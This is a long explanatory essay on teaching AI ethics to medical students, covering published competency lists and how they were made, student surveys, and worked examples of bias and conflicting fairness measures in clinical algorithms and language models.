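A teacher would still have to turn the headings into abilities that can be taught and tested. "Consent and Socio-legal Obligations" is a heading, but the reviewers define a competency as an ability. A usable version might be "tells a patient how software contributed to a recommendation, and checks that the patient has understood". An examiner could test this with an actor who plays the patient and asks whether the tool works for people like them. To prepare, students might spend one session on why a risk score can be less accurate for some patients, and another rehearsing the conversation.

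The wording of an objective can also imply an answer to an ethical question without giving an argument for it. The second objective seems to imply that doctors need consent whenever they use a model's prediction, including a risk score that runs automatically on every patient in the hospital. A student who learns the objective as written may not realise that Katznelson and Gerke, for example, left the question open.

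The levels are not very stable. The reviewers began with a fourth level, "sub-competency", between competency and objective, but dropped it because different attempts at sorting gave inconsistent groups. The difference in totals between a list of 25 subcompetencies and a list of 37 objectives therefore means little.

### Who decides what goes on a list

For *Competencies for the Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools by Health Care Professionals* (2023), Russell and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on the use of AI tools in health care. The researchers looked for recurring themes in the transcripts, drafted competency statements, asked the experts for feedback and agreed on the final wording among themselves. The final list has six domains and 25 subcompetencies, and is meant for health professionals in general, including doctors. The interviews took place in 2021, before ChatGPT was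 released, so the experts can't have been thinking much about today's note-writing tools and chatbots.

Other groups have used the Delphi method. For *Artificial intelligence in medical education curriculum* (2022), Çalışkan, Demir and Karaca ran three rounds in 2020 with experts from different backgrounds. A Canadian Delphi study by Singla and colleagues (2024) covers theory, ethics, law, application and communication. McGrath and colleagues regard the Canadian study as strong evidence of consensus on what to teach, but they criticise it for not explaining how a student's skills should develop between medical school and independent practice. They also say it concentrates on knowledge and skills at the expense of attitudes, such as how far to trust a tool.

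*What and When* (Simoni, Pereira and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, describes a Delphi panel that researchers at the University of Navarra in Spain ran in four rounds between May 2024 and January 2025. Answers to an open question in the first round yielded 78 possible learning objectives. In the second, panel members scored each objective from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) and could add comments. The researchers then revised the objectives and ran a similar third round.

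The researchers judged agreement by the median score and the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the scores. If an objective has a median of 6 and an interquartile range of 1, the typical panel member agrees with it, and the middle half of the panel are within a point of each other. If the median is 6 but the interquartile range is 4, a sizeable minority has doubts, and the researchers have a reason to reword the objective or drop it.

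The final list has seven competencies and 37 objectives that cover both understanding AI and using it ethically, with suggestions for when to teach them. The panel for the first three rounds was 14 medical students and two professors. Ten international experts in medical education and AI joined only in the fourth round, after the students had suggested most of the content and filtered it. The list is therefore closer to a student view checked by experts than to an expert consensus. That isn't necessarily bad, since students know what their courses lack, but few of them have seen how these tools fail on a busy ward.

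McGrath and colleagues built their framework, AI-PACE, from publications instead of a panel. One person screened 643 records and kept 23 articles, all focused on US programmes. The framework has four parts: psychomotor (skills), affective (attitudes), cognitive (knowledge) and embedded (teaching that continues from the first year of medical school into practice).

Two further lists come from committees. The International Advisory Committee for Artificial Intelligence (IACAI), which the AAMC convened with four international education bodies, produced the AAMC's *IACAI AI Integration Framework* (2026), drawing on discussions, a scan of developments and workshops with educators. The AAMC's *International Advisory Council for AI* lists 18 members, including one student, from every inhabited continent except mainland Africa. It still labels the vision document behind the framework a draft.

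The AAMC's national competencies have the strongest institutional backing in the US. The AAMC wants students and doctors to share a foundation in core AI concepts, understand the ethical, legal and professional implications of AI in care, and be able to use and evaluate the tools alongside other professions. Members of the working group nominated themselves after an open call, and the AAMC planned to use AI to help develop and review the competencies. They are part of its *New and Emerging Areas in Medicine Competency Series*, which is meant to guide course design and feedback to learners, not high-stakes exams or accreditation, so a school that ignores them shouldn't be risking its accreditation.

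These lists, like the 12 publications in Weidener and Fischer's review, are not fully independent judgements. Haibo Wang of Sun Yat-sen University is a co-author of AI-PACE and a member of IACAI. Ken Masters, another IACAI member, wrote a 2020 framework that is both a source for AI-PACE and one of the 54 publications in the scoping review. The 54 also include the proposals by McCoy and colleagues and by Katznelson and Gerke, as well as Weidener and Fischer's seven principles.

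### How much of the scoping review's list is ethics?

The 170 learning objectives in *What Should the AI Era Doctor Know?* fall into seven domains:

| Domain | Competencies | Learning objectives | Example of what students do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | 4 | 13 | Decide when to question or override a possibly biased output |
| AI law and regulation | 5 | 17 | Explain who may be liable for an AI-related treatment error |
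| AI professionalism | 4 | 15 | Explain a prediction to a patient, including its probability |
| Clinical applications | 5 | 30 | Choose a suitable tool for a clinical problem |
| Critical appraisal of output | 5 | 33 | Judge whether training data suit the patients at hand |
| Research and innovation | 3 | 13 | Interpret a study that uses machine learning |
| Theory and foundations | 11 | 49 | Explain how a neural network learns |
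| Total | 37 | 170 | |

Ethics, law and professionalism account for 13 of the 37 competencies and 45 of the 170 objectives (26%). Theory alone accounts for 49 objectives. McCoy and colleagues compare AI to MRI, which they think doctors can use without learning the physics, but some of the technical objectives require far more. For example, students train their own classifiers and prepare data for convolutional neural networks, a type of model common in image analysis.

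Nearly half of the **ethics** domain is about bias and equity. Students are expected to explain where bias comes from, recognise that it can enter at several stages of development and use, find real examples, and consider what a doctor should do about it. The other objectives deal with fair access to AI, the use of health data, and responsibility, transparency and patients' rights. One refers to the four principles by name. Another covers when a large language model would be unsafe or inappropriate to use.

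The **law** domain covers consent, privacy, data stewardship, liability and the approval of AI products. One privacy objective covers the risk of entering sensitive health information into a public chatbot, which some students may already be doing when they use AI to write patient notes. Eleven of the 17 objectives only require students to explain, define, describe or identify something. These include all three objectives on liability, so a student could meet those in a written exam without deciding what to do after an error.

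**Professionalism** is mainly about communication. Students explain what a tool does and why the doctor is using it, respond to patients' worries and misconceptions, and make decisions jointly with patients. They also consider which parts of a doctor's work might be taken over by software and which must stay under human judgement.

Where a topic is placed matters because it may determine who teaches it. Consent comes under law here, whereas Weidener and Fischer tied it to autonomy. A lawyer might teach students what a doctor must disclose, while an ethicist might teach them what a patient would want to know. Explaining AI to patients comes under a third heading, professionalism, although a doctor has to do all of this in a single conversation.

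The reviewers also measured how strongly the domains were connected, using objectives that relate to competencies in more than one domain. Of the total weight of the links from clinical applications to other domains, 59% goes to critical appraisal and only about 5% to ethics, law and professionalism combined. A course that followed this pattern would have students check a diagnostic tool's accuracy in one class and discuss its fairness in another. The pattern reflects how the 54 publications were worded, and teachers can combine the two topics.

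The list also needs editing before a school could use it. One objective about preparing data appears word for word under two competencies, though one of them is meant to cover bias. Another objective is to "teach students" how to judge online sources, which describes the teacher's task instead of what students should learn to do.

### What other lists add

None of the 170 objectives mentions automation bias or the loss of clinical skills by name, although several cover the need to reject bad outputs. McGrath and colleagues emphasise automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion (unwarranted distrust of a tool), in the affective part of AI-PACE. They want preclinical students to recognise automation bias, value privacy and be sceptical of black-box models. In the clinical years, students practise explaining results to patients and adjusting their trust to what a tool can do. Residents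 check AI outputs during their specialty rotations, and practising doctors learn to select and oversee tools.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that doctors assess an AI output as they would a junior colleague's work. The comparison is helpful because supervisors already know how to give someone more freedom as they prove reliable. McGrath and colleagues also cite a proposal by Gin and colleagues to judge AI tools on ability, integrity and benevolence, as supervisors judge trainees. A hospital can test ability, but integrity and benevolence are harder to apply because software has no professional duty to the patient, and Mittelstadt argued that the company behind it may not have one either.

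In the list by Russell and colleagues, the ethics domain is more about society than the consultation. Health professionals should be able to explain how social, economic and political systems influence AI tools, and how this affects justice and equity. The domain on evaluating tools also covers bias, alongside accuracy and safety. Checking for bias is useful in practice because if a tool performs badly for one group, that is a reason not to use it on them.

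The AAMC calls the third of the IACAI framework's 12 domains "AI Ethical and Responsible Use". It covers bias, privacy, transparency, accountability and the four principles, as well as the risk that overreliance on AI will undermine skill development. But much of the domain is about academic honesty. Students should record which tool they used, what they asked it and how they checked the answer, and they shouldn't present AI-generated work as their own. This suits how most students now use AI, which is for studying, but it is less useful preparation for treating patients. The domain doesn't mention patients' consent, though its rule against entering patient data into a public AI system applies directly on the ward.

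### What students want to learn

Weidener and Fischer (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, report the largest survey of students' views on the ethical content. In June and July 2023, 487 medical students in Germany, Austria and Switzerland rated eight possible topics on a five-point scale. The table shows the share who found each topic quite or very relevant, and the main places where the scoping review's list covers it.

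| Topic | Students who rated it relevant | Where it appears in the scoping review's list |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 92% | Ethics, law, professionalism |
| Safety | 87% | Critical appraisal |
| Informed consent | 86% | Law |
| Explainability | 85% | Professionalism, theory |
| Bias | 84% | Ethics, theory |
| Fairness | 84% | Ethics |
| Autonomy | 83% | Ethics, professionalism |
| Data privacy | 79% | Ethics, law |

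Students and experts appear to agree almost completely. At least three in four students also wanted AI ethics in the curriculum, and only 5% thought current teaching was adequate. Of the 487 students, 21 (4.3%) had been taught any AI ethics in their degree, though 87% had received some ethics teaching.

Schools can't use these ratings to decide what to prioritise, however. The researchers chose the topics, and a student could rate all eight very relevant without having to choose between them. Six of the eight ratings are within about four percentage points of each other. Students who had already used chatbots rated consent as more relevant than other students did, but this was the only significant difference in eight comparisons, so it could easily be chance. Weidener and Fischer estimate that they reached at least 2,000 students, which would make the response rate 24% or less, so keen students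 may be over-represented here too.

A smaller survey found bigger differences. In November 2022, Kimmerle, Timm and colleagues asked 58 students at the University of Tübingen which of nine subjects a course should include, with no limit on how many they could choose (*Medical Students’ Attitudes Toward AI in Medicine*, 2023). Reliability came first with 95%, followed by risks (90%), how AI works (78%), and ethics and areas of application (76% each). Only 47% chose legal aspects, and the same share chose the technical basics.

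Students and competency lists seem to differ most on law and liability. The scoping review lists more objectives for law than for ethics, and practising physicians told the AMA that clear liability rules were the regulatory step they wanted most. Students don't yet sign prescriptions or worry about being sued, so they may underestimate how much liability will matter to them. However, 58 students at one German university are weak evidence, and 92% of Weidener and Fischer's respondents wanted to learn about responsibility, which overlaps with liability.

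Doctors later in their training may want less ethics teaching. In *AIFM-ed Curriculum Framework for Postgraduate Family Medicine Education on Artificial Intelligence*, Canadian residents said they would rather learn how AI tools are used in practice, with less attention to ethical, legal and social issues. One wanted to learn how to write good prompts, not the history of ChatGPT. Ethics teachers could respond by teaching through practical questions, since a resident who doesn't want a lecture on privacy may still want to know whether it is safe to paste a patient's letter into a chatbot.

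Expert and student opinions are also partly mixed in the literature. The survey by Kimmerle and colleagues is one of the 54 publications in the scoping review, so some of the review's "proposed competencies" were originally survey options that students selected.

### Does agreement make a list right?

The abstract of *What Should the AI Era Doctor Know?* describes most of the review's sources as opinion-based and theoretical, though its table classes only 24 of the 54 (44%) as editorials or opinion pieces. Five are Delphi studies. Thirty-six sources contain untried proposals, and only eight report a pilot course with evaluated outcomes. None comes from Africa or Latin America, where hospitals may use different tools and have fewer specialists to check them.

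A Delphi study shows that a panel rated a statement highly. The statement would improve care only if a school taught it, students learned it, remembered it years later and acted on it under pressure, and their actions benefited patients. Any of these steps could fail. A student might define automation bias correctly in an exam and still accept a tool's wrong diagnosis at the end of a night shift.

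The method also tends to produce agreement because organisers revise or remove statements that divide the panel, and vague statements are easier to support than precise ones. One objective in the scoping review's list is to apply ethical principles when using AI in clinical or educational contexts. Panel members would probably all accept this, but an examiner would probably not know how to mark it. Mittelstadt criticised AI principles for this kind of shallow agreement. A statement such as "tells every patient when AI has drafted their notes" would be more informative because it would divide a panel.

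Panels also usually judge each item separately, without asking what a school should drop to make room for it. If each objective in the scoping review's list took one session, a school would need 170 sessions, including 45 for ethics, law and professionalism. Teachers can cover several objectives in one session, but not that many. Patients are largely missing from the process. Simoni and colleagues had students, professors and experts on their panel, and the AAMC names no patient representative among IACAI's members, although several of the objectives concern what patients should be told and what they should decide.

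Agreement is still useful. Schools that share a list can pool cases and exam questions, and researchers can compare courses that have the same aims. Few older subjects entered the curriculum because a trial showed that they helped patients, so it would be unfair to require such a trial only for AI ethics.

Some objectives also don't depend on better health outcomes. Students should keep patients' records out of public chatbots because patients have a right to confidentiality, even if no study finds that this makes them healthier. For an objective like that, a school needs a sound ethical or legal argument and evidence that its students comply. An objective about catching a model's errors, by contrast, is meant only to prevent harm, so a school would want to know whether students who had the teaching catch more errors than those who didn't.

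## What should students learn about biased data and fairness?

Doctors see patients one at a time, so they will often not notice that a model is failing one group of them. Students therefore need to know how bias gets into a model, how to read accuracy figures for separate groups, and what to ask of the hospital or company that supplies the tool. They also need to know why people who all want a fair model can disagree about which model is fair.

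Articles on AI ethics in medical education discuss bias much more often than fairness. *Ethical considerations for teaching with artificial intelligence* (Itani, Gronseth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 82 articles published between 2018 and October 2023, of which 74% discussed bias, 27% fairness and 22% discrimination. Bias is largely a question of fact, such as whether a tool misses more cancers in one group, while fairness also involves a choice about which errors to accept.

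### Who is in the training data

Training reduces a model's total error across all the training records. If nine in ten records come from one group, mistakes about everyone else add little to the total, so training can produce a model that works well mainly for the majority. The smaller group may also have too few records to cover the different ways a disease appears in it.

*Introduction to Fundamental AI and Ethical Considerations* (Cunningham, Velasquez and colleagues, 2026) describes a session for first-year students in San Antonio and gives the example of skin cancer tools that perform worse on darker skin. The contrast between a mole and the skin around it depends on skin tone. The kind of cancer can differ too, so a collection of photographs from mostly pale patients may contain few examples of the melanoma that Katznelson and Gerke's imagined patient has, which usually grows on the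 palms, on the soles or under the nails.

In this invented example, 10,000 people have a suspicious mole photographed, 9,000 with lighter skin (group A) and 1,000 with darker skin (group B). To keep the arithmetic simple, 10% of each group have cancer.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Patients with cancer | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cancers the tool flags | 810 | 60 | 870 |
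| Cancers the tool misses | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% | 87% |

The maker could truthfully advertise a sensitivity of 87%, although the tool misses 40% of the cancers in group B. The overall figure is close to group A's because nine in ten cancers are in group A. In a clinic with equal numbers of cancers in each group, the tool's overall sensitivity would be 75%.

### What the model learns to predict

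The standard teaching case, which Katznelson and Gerke also cite, is a program for finding patients with high health needs. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to information that outside researchers rarely get: the program's inputs and scores, the label its developers had chosen, and the patients' later outcomes. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year.

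The program ranked patients for a care management scheme, which gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and extra appointments. The health system automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They found that, in effect, Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same help. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

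The developers had left race out of the inputs, which included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, medicines and past costs. The bias came from the label. They had trained the program to predict the next year's medical costs, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more, but among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest the gap arises because even insured people can lack transport, childcare or time off work, and because Black patients may trust doctors less or receive worse treatment from them.

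The score predicted cost almost equally well for both races. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. A developer who checked the program only against cost, the label it was trained to predict, would have found little wrong, even though an accurate prediction of cost was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

The researchers used a simulation to estimate the effect on selection. They took the White patient just above the cut-off and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic illnesses. They repeated this until the two were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

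These percentages are easy to misquote. The 46.5% figure is the proportion of selected patients who would be Black, but Weiner, Dankwa-Mullan and colleagues (2024) write in *Ethical Challenges and Evolving Strategies in the Integration of Artificial Intelligence* that Black patients would receive "46.5% additional care".

The simulation used data on how ill each patient turned out to be, which would not be available when a model makes its prediction. The researchers therefore also trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

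| Label | Black patients, as a share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also captured more of the illness and less of the spending, which might be a drawback for a health system that runs the scheme to save money. Choosing the label therefore partly meant deciding the scheme's purpose.

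The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

This is a good case to teach because the bias could arise without anyone being prejudiced or careless. However, Obermeyer and colleagues measured need mainly by counting illnesses, and the sickest patients may not be the ones who benefit most from extra nursing. A trial of the care scheme would be needed to settle that. A student who raises this question has understood the point about labels.

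### How staff measured the patients

The hospital recorded cost correctly, but cost was the wrong thing to predict. Bias can also arise when developers choose the right thing to predict but the records are less accurate for some patients than for others.

Pain records are one example of data that can be biased, because no blood test measures pain and the record depends on what a doctor or nurse believes. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study in which half of a sample of White medical students and residents held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people. Those who held these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower. A model trained on such ratings would learn the error as if it were a fact about the patient, and more records from the same doctors wouldn't correct it.

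Missing diagnoses have a similar effect. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) compare identifying diabetes by giving everyone a blood test with asking people whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them. The second method counts people with undiagnosed diabetes as healthy, so a model trained on those labels could underestimate risk in groups that see doctors less often. This should particularly interest medical students, who will write some of the records used to train future models.

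### Where the hospital uses the tool

A tool can work well where it was built and badly elsewhere. Coots and colleagues discuss an American Heart Association score that predicts a heart failure patient's risk of dying in hospital. Doctors use it to help decide who gets intensive or specialist care. The score includes race and rates Black patients as lower risk because fewer of the Black patients in its training data died.

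That finding surprised researchers, and one possible explanation is which patients were included in the data. Earlier work had found that patients who had recently seen a cardiologist at the hospital were more likely to be admitted to its cardiology service, and that access to those appointments differed by race. The Black patients in the data may therefore have had better care beforehand than Black patients in general. At a hospital that mainly serves poor and uninsured people, the score might underestimate their risk and direct intensive care elsewhere. Coots and colleagues offer this as a caution and have not measured it.

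A risk calculator can become less accurate over time, just as it can when used in a new place. Coots and colleagues report that an older calculator for heart attacks and strokes now overestimates risk in every racial group. Researchers attribute this to better treatment and to changes in smoking and other risk factors.

### Do language models give different patients different advice?

Researchers usually test a language model for bias by giving it the same case many times, changing only the patient's description. In the largest such test, a team at Mount Sinai in New York gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and more often advised no further tests for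 those with low incomes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for other patients.

In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in patients with gut complaints. They asked ten models four questions about each of 100 cases and varied the patient's background in 33 ways. The models' odds of recommending a mental health assessment were about 1.5 times as high for low-income patients as for patients with no background given, and 1.6 times as high for Black homeless patients.

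Students should discuss whether this is bias. Homeless people may well need mental health care more often, and a kind doctor might offer it. But a homeless patient who comes in with stomach pain could reasonably object if the doctor raised their mental health because they were homeless. The experiment can show that a patient's background changed the advice, but people still have to judge whether that change was appropriate.

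Studies that focus on race have found less. Young and Matthews tested 17 models on pain cases in November 2026, either stating the patient's race and sex or implying them through a name. In their larger experiment, none of 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests, and every difference in pain rating was too small to matter much. They were less sure about opioids because their smaller experiment could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended a strong opioid.

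In the same study, answers varied widely between models. For the same White male patients, one model chose the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%. A hospital that looked only for differences by race could easily overlook this.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) also found no significant effect of race or sex. ChatGPT Health rated the case as less urgent than it was for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients. With only 960 answers, the true gap could be anywhere from about 8 points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them, which is far too uncertain to count as evidence that the tool is fair.

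Other audits have found effects that vary with the model. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked ten models how urgently children needed emergency care. The instructions told the models to ignore race, insurance, housing and similar details. One model still changed its answer in 16% of cases when the researchers added such a detail, and further training on triage cases cut this to 5%. Larger models and models built for medicine were not reliably more consistent. Some of the changes may have come from adding a sentence, whatever it said, since the original version of each case had no added sentence.

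*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, an audit using dental X-rays, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave women a slightly better outlook, by about 0.04 points on a five-point scale, while GPT-5.4 showed no sex effect. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that one of them, Qwen, suggested women needed less pain medication.

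In large studies, a patient's income, housing and gender identity have changed the advice language models gave, while the evidence on race is mixed and depends on the task. A teacher therefore shouldn't present "language models are racist" or "newer models have solved this" as a finding. All these studies used written cases or stored images, so nobody knows how much of the effect reaches patients after a doctor has read the model's answer.

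### Why measures of fairness can conflict

Even with perfect records, people would disagree about what makes a model fair. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints an article by Kusner and Loftus that explains several common definitions of fairness. The table adapts four of them to medicine and adds a fifth, equal predictive value.

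| Measure | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | The model doesn't use race or another sensitive trait | Other inputs can carry the same information |
| Demographic parity | The model flags the same share of each group | One group may have more of the disease |
| Equality of opportunity | Ill patients have the same chance of a flag in each group | Bias may have affected who counts as ill |
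| Individual fairness | Similar patients get similar results | People disagree about who is similar |
| Equal predictive value | A flag means the same chance of disease in each group | It can require different error rates |

The program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied satisfied unawareness, since it didn't use race as an input, but it was still biased. The other fairness measures are harder to dismiss, and a model often can't satisfy all of them at once.

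For example, a disease might affect 20% of the 1,000 patients in group C and 5% of the 1,000 patients in group D. A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups seems to treat them equally.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 50 |
| Ill patients flagged | 180 | 45 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 | 95 |
| All patients flagged | 260 | 140 |
| Positive predictive value | 180 of 260 (69%) | 45 of 140 (32%) |

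Equality of opportunity holds, because an ill patient has a 90% chance of being flagged in either group. Predictive value is unequal, because about two in three flagged patients in group C are ill, compared with only one in three in group D. If flagged patients then have a biopsy, most of the biopsies in group D will be unnecessary.

This isn't a fault that better programming could remove. If *p* is the share of the group who are ill, the formula is:

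positive predictive value = (*p* × sensitivity) ÷ [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)]

When sensitivity and specificity are the same in two groups but *p* differs, the predictive values must also differ, unless the model never flags a healthy person. To raise group D's predictive value to 69% while still catching 45 of its 50 ill patients, the model could flag only 20 healthy people instead of 95, which requires a specificity of about 98%. The usual way to get higher specificity from the same model is to raise the cut-off for group D, but the model would then miss more of the group's ill patients.

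Demographic parity would make things worse here. The model would have to flag 260 people in group D, as it does in group C, and at least 210 of them would be healthy because only 50 people in group D are ill.

Which measure matters most depends on what happens after the model flags a patient. If the next step is a cheap blood test and the disease is deadly, equal sensitivity seems more important, because a missed case does far more harm than a false alarm. Predictive value deserves more weight if the next step is risky surgery.

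Coots and colleagues go further and argue that making groups equal on these measures can harm the patients it is meant to protect. Their main example is lung cancer screening, where one risk calculator recommends a scan for anyone with a risk above 2%. In their data, 74% of Black, 62% of White, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian people had a risk above that threshold. To screen every group at the White rate, doctors would have to scan Asian and Hispanic people with risks as low as 1.2% and leave out Black people with risks below about 2.6%. Some people would then have scans likely to do them more harm than good, and others would miss scans likely to help them.

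They make the same argument about missed cancers. With the 2% line, the calculator fails to recommend a scan for 44% of Hispanic people who have lung cancer but only 10% of Black people who do. Using a different line for each group could bring the figure to about 15% for every group, but this would again mean scanning many people at low risk.

The argument is convincing if the risk estimates are right for every group and a scan starts to do more good than harm at a risk of 2%, but neither is guaranteed. If the calculator gave Hispanic people a risk of 1% when their true risk was 3%, the 44% would reflect a bad model rather than a healthier population. In the skin cancer example, both groups had the same rate of disease, so a difference in prevalence can't explain why the tool missed more cancers in group B. A gap in error rates is a good reason to investigate, but a hospital can't determine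 from the gap alone what to change.

### Should a model use a patient's race?

A doctor who knew the figures for groups C and D would take a flag more seriously in group C than in group D. If the groups were racial, the doctor would be using race to interpret a test. Whether software should do this is one of the most heated debates in the field. The debate began over simple formulas, well before language models.

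Coots and colleagues report that critics of race-based tools think putting race into a formula teaches doctors to treat race as a biological fact. In these tools, race mostly stands in for factors such as income, education, exposure to pollution and access to care, which vary widely within any racial group. A formula can also turn past disadvantage into worse treatment. One calculator gave Black and Hispanic women a lower estimated chance than White women of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean. Critics feared that doctors would then discourage these women from trying.

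Supporters reply that leaving race out can make a tool less accurate for the people it is supposed to protect. The best-known example is kidney function, which laboratories estimate from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Older equations gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same creatinine level. Critics objected that this adjustment made Black patients look healthier than they were and could delay a transplant. Many hospitals responded by reporting the non-Black estimate for everyone. But Coots and colleagues argue that the adjustment was meant to make the estimates accurate, and that without it Black patients looked sicker than they were, which could lead to wrong diagnoses and unnecessary treatment.

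Researchers have since avoided part of the dispute by developing calculators that leave out race. A newer kidney equation replaces race with cystatin C, another substance in the blood, and is about equally accurate across groups. A new heart risk calculator uses the level of deprivation in a patient's postal area instead, and its developers report that its predictions work well for Black patients. The new birth calculator is about as accurate overall as the old one, but its developers didn't report its accuracy for each group, and the skin cancer example showed that overall accuracy isn't enough to tell how well a tool works for each group.

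Removing race from a risk calculator can still have unintended effects. Coots and colleagues cite an estimate that about 17 million fewer Americans would be eligible for statins or blood pressure drugs under the new heart calculator, with a larger share of Black than White adults affected. The change could harm these people, or it could spare them drugs they don't need, since the old calculator overestimated everyone's risk.

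The stakes may also be lower than the argument makes them seem. Coots and colleagues built two simple models of diabetes risk from a survey of about 18,000 Americans, one with race and one without. The model without race underestimated risk for Asian people and overestimated it for White people. Yet 94% of people got the same screening advice from both models, and using race improved the overall benefit of screening by only 0.2%. Most people whose advice changed were close to the cut-off, where a blood test does little good or harm. The researchers assumed that the cost of a test and the benefit of finding diabetes are the same for everyone, and they didn't try to quantify stigma.

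Leaving race out doesn't make a model fair, as the cost program showed, but a small gain in accuracy isn't obviously worth the harm that including race may do. A sensible approach is to ask what race is standing in for and whether the hospital could measure that directly, as with cystatin C. If it can't, the next question is how many patients would get different care and whether they would be better off. Whether the law allows the use of race is a separate question.

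### Can a doctor at the bedside detect bias?

The proposals generally involve teaching students to recognise bias, examine a tool before using it, and question or override an output that may be biased. Cunningham and colleagues expect students to explain how training data can lead to biased outputs and to use their own judgement when applying a recommendation. The proposals put less emphasis on reporting a suspected bias.

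Bias is much harder to recognise on a ward than in a lecture. Suppose a doctor uses the skin cancer tool from the first example and sees five patients from group B with cancer in a year. The tool misses 40% of such patients, but 34% of doctors in this position would see it miss at most one of the five and notice nothing unusual. If the tool worked as well for group B as for group A, about 8% of doctors would still see it miss two or more and might wrongly suspect bias. In practice, bias is even harder to spot, because a patient whom the tool wrongly clears may go home and get the diagnosis from somebody else.

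Obermeyer and colleagues provide some evidence from real decisions. Doctors could look at a patient's records before deciding whether to enrol them in the care scheme, so they could have corrected the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores would have given 26.9%. Other things also affected enrolment, such as which clinic a patient attended, but doctors clearly didn't remove most of the bias.

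A student can't test a chatbot for bias by entering a single case twice and changing only the patient's race, because models often change their answers even when the case stays the same. Young and Matthews cite a study in which one clinical AI system chose a different action in 8.7% of repeated runs, and in 17.9% when the decision was about caution with controlled drugs. Researchers need many cases and several runs of each to separate bias from this noise.

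Detecting a pattern of bias is therefore mainly a job for the hospital or the maker, which can compare results for thousands of patients. A doctor can still ask them for the right information:

- how many patients from each group, and how many ill ones, the developers tested the tool on;
- the sensitivity and positive predictive value for each group, with the margin of error;
- what the label was, and whether anyone has compared it with a direct measure of health;
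- how the tool has performed at hospitals with similar patients.

Often nobody will know whether an AI tool is less safe for some social groups. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found only four suitable studies of AI triage in real clinics. None compared safety between social groups, although two had collected enough data to do so.

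The doctor's one advantage over the hospital's statistics is knowing the patient. A doctor may notice that someone with six chronic illnesses has a surprisingly low risk score, or that a patient's skin looks nothing like the maker's sample photographs. The doctor then has good reason to set the output aside, whether or not the tool is biased in general. But overriding it helps only that patient, and the doctor's judgement may be biased too, as the study of pain ratings suggests. The doctor should therefore also report the case, so that someone with access to everyone's results can check whether it was a single error or part of a pattern.

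## What should students learn about black-box models and when to overrule them?

A doctor who doubts a black-box model's output can't find out for certain how the model produced it, and the explanations that come with some tools are less informative than they look. Evidence that a tool works on similar patients is usually a better reason to trust it than such an explanation. Students also need practice at disagreeing with software, because doctors often follow its wrong advice, even after training, and sometimes ignore its correct advice.

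### Complex models and secret models

Some models are black boxes because they are complex. An image classifier may contain millions of adjustable numbers, none of which stands for anything a doctor would recognise, such as "fluid in the left lung". Its developers can inspect every number and still be unable to say why it flagged a particular scan. Publishing the model doesn't help much. Anyone can download and inspect some language models, but their answers remain hard to explain.

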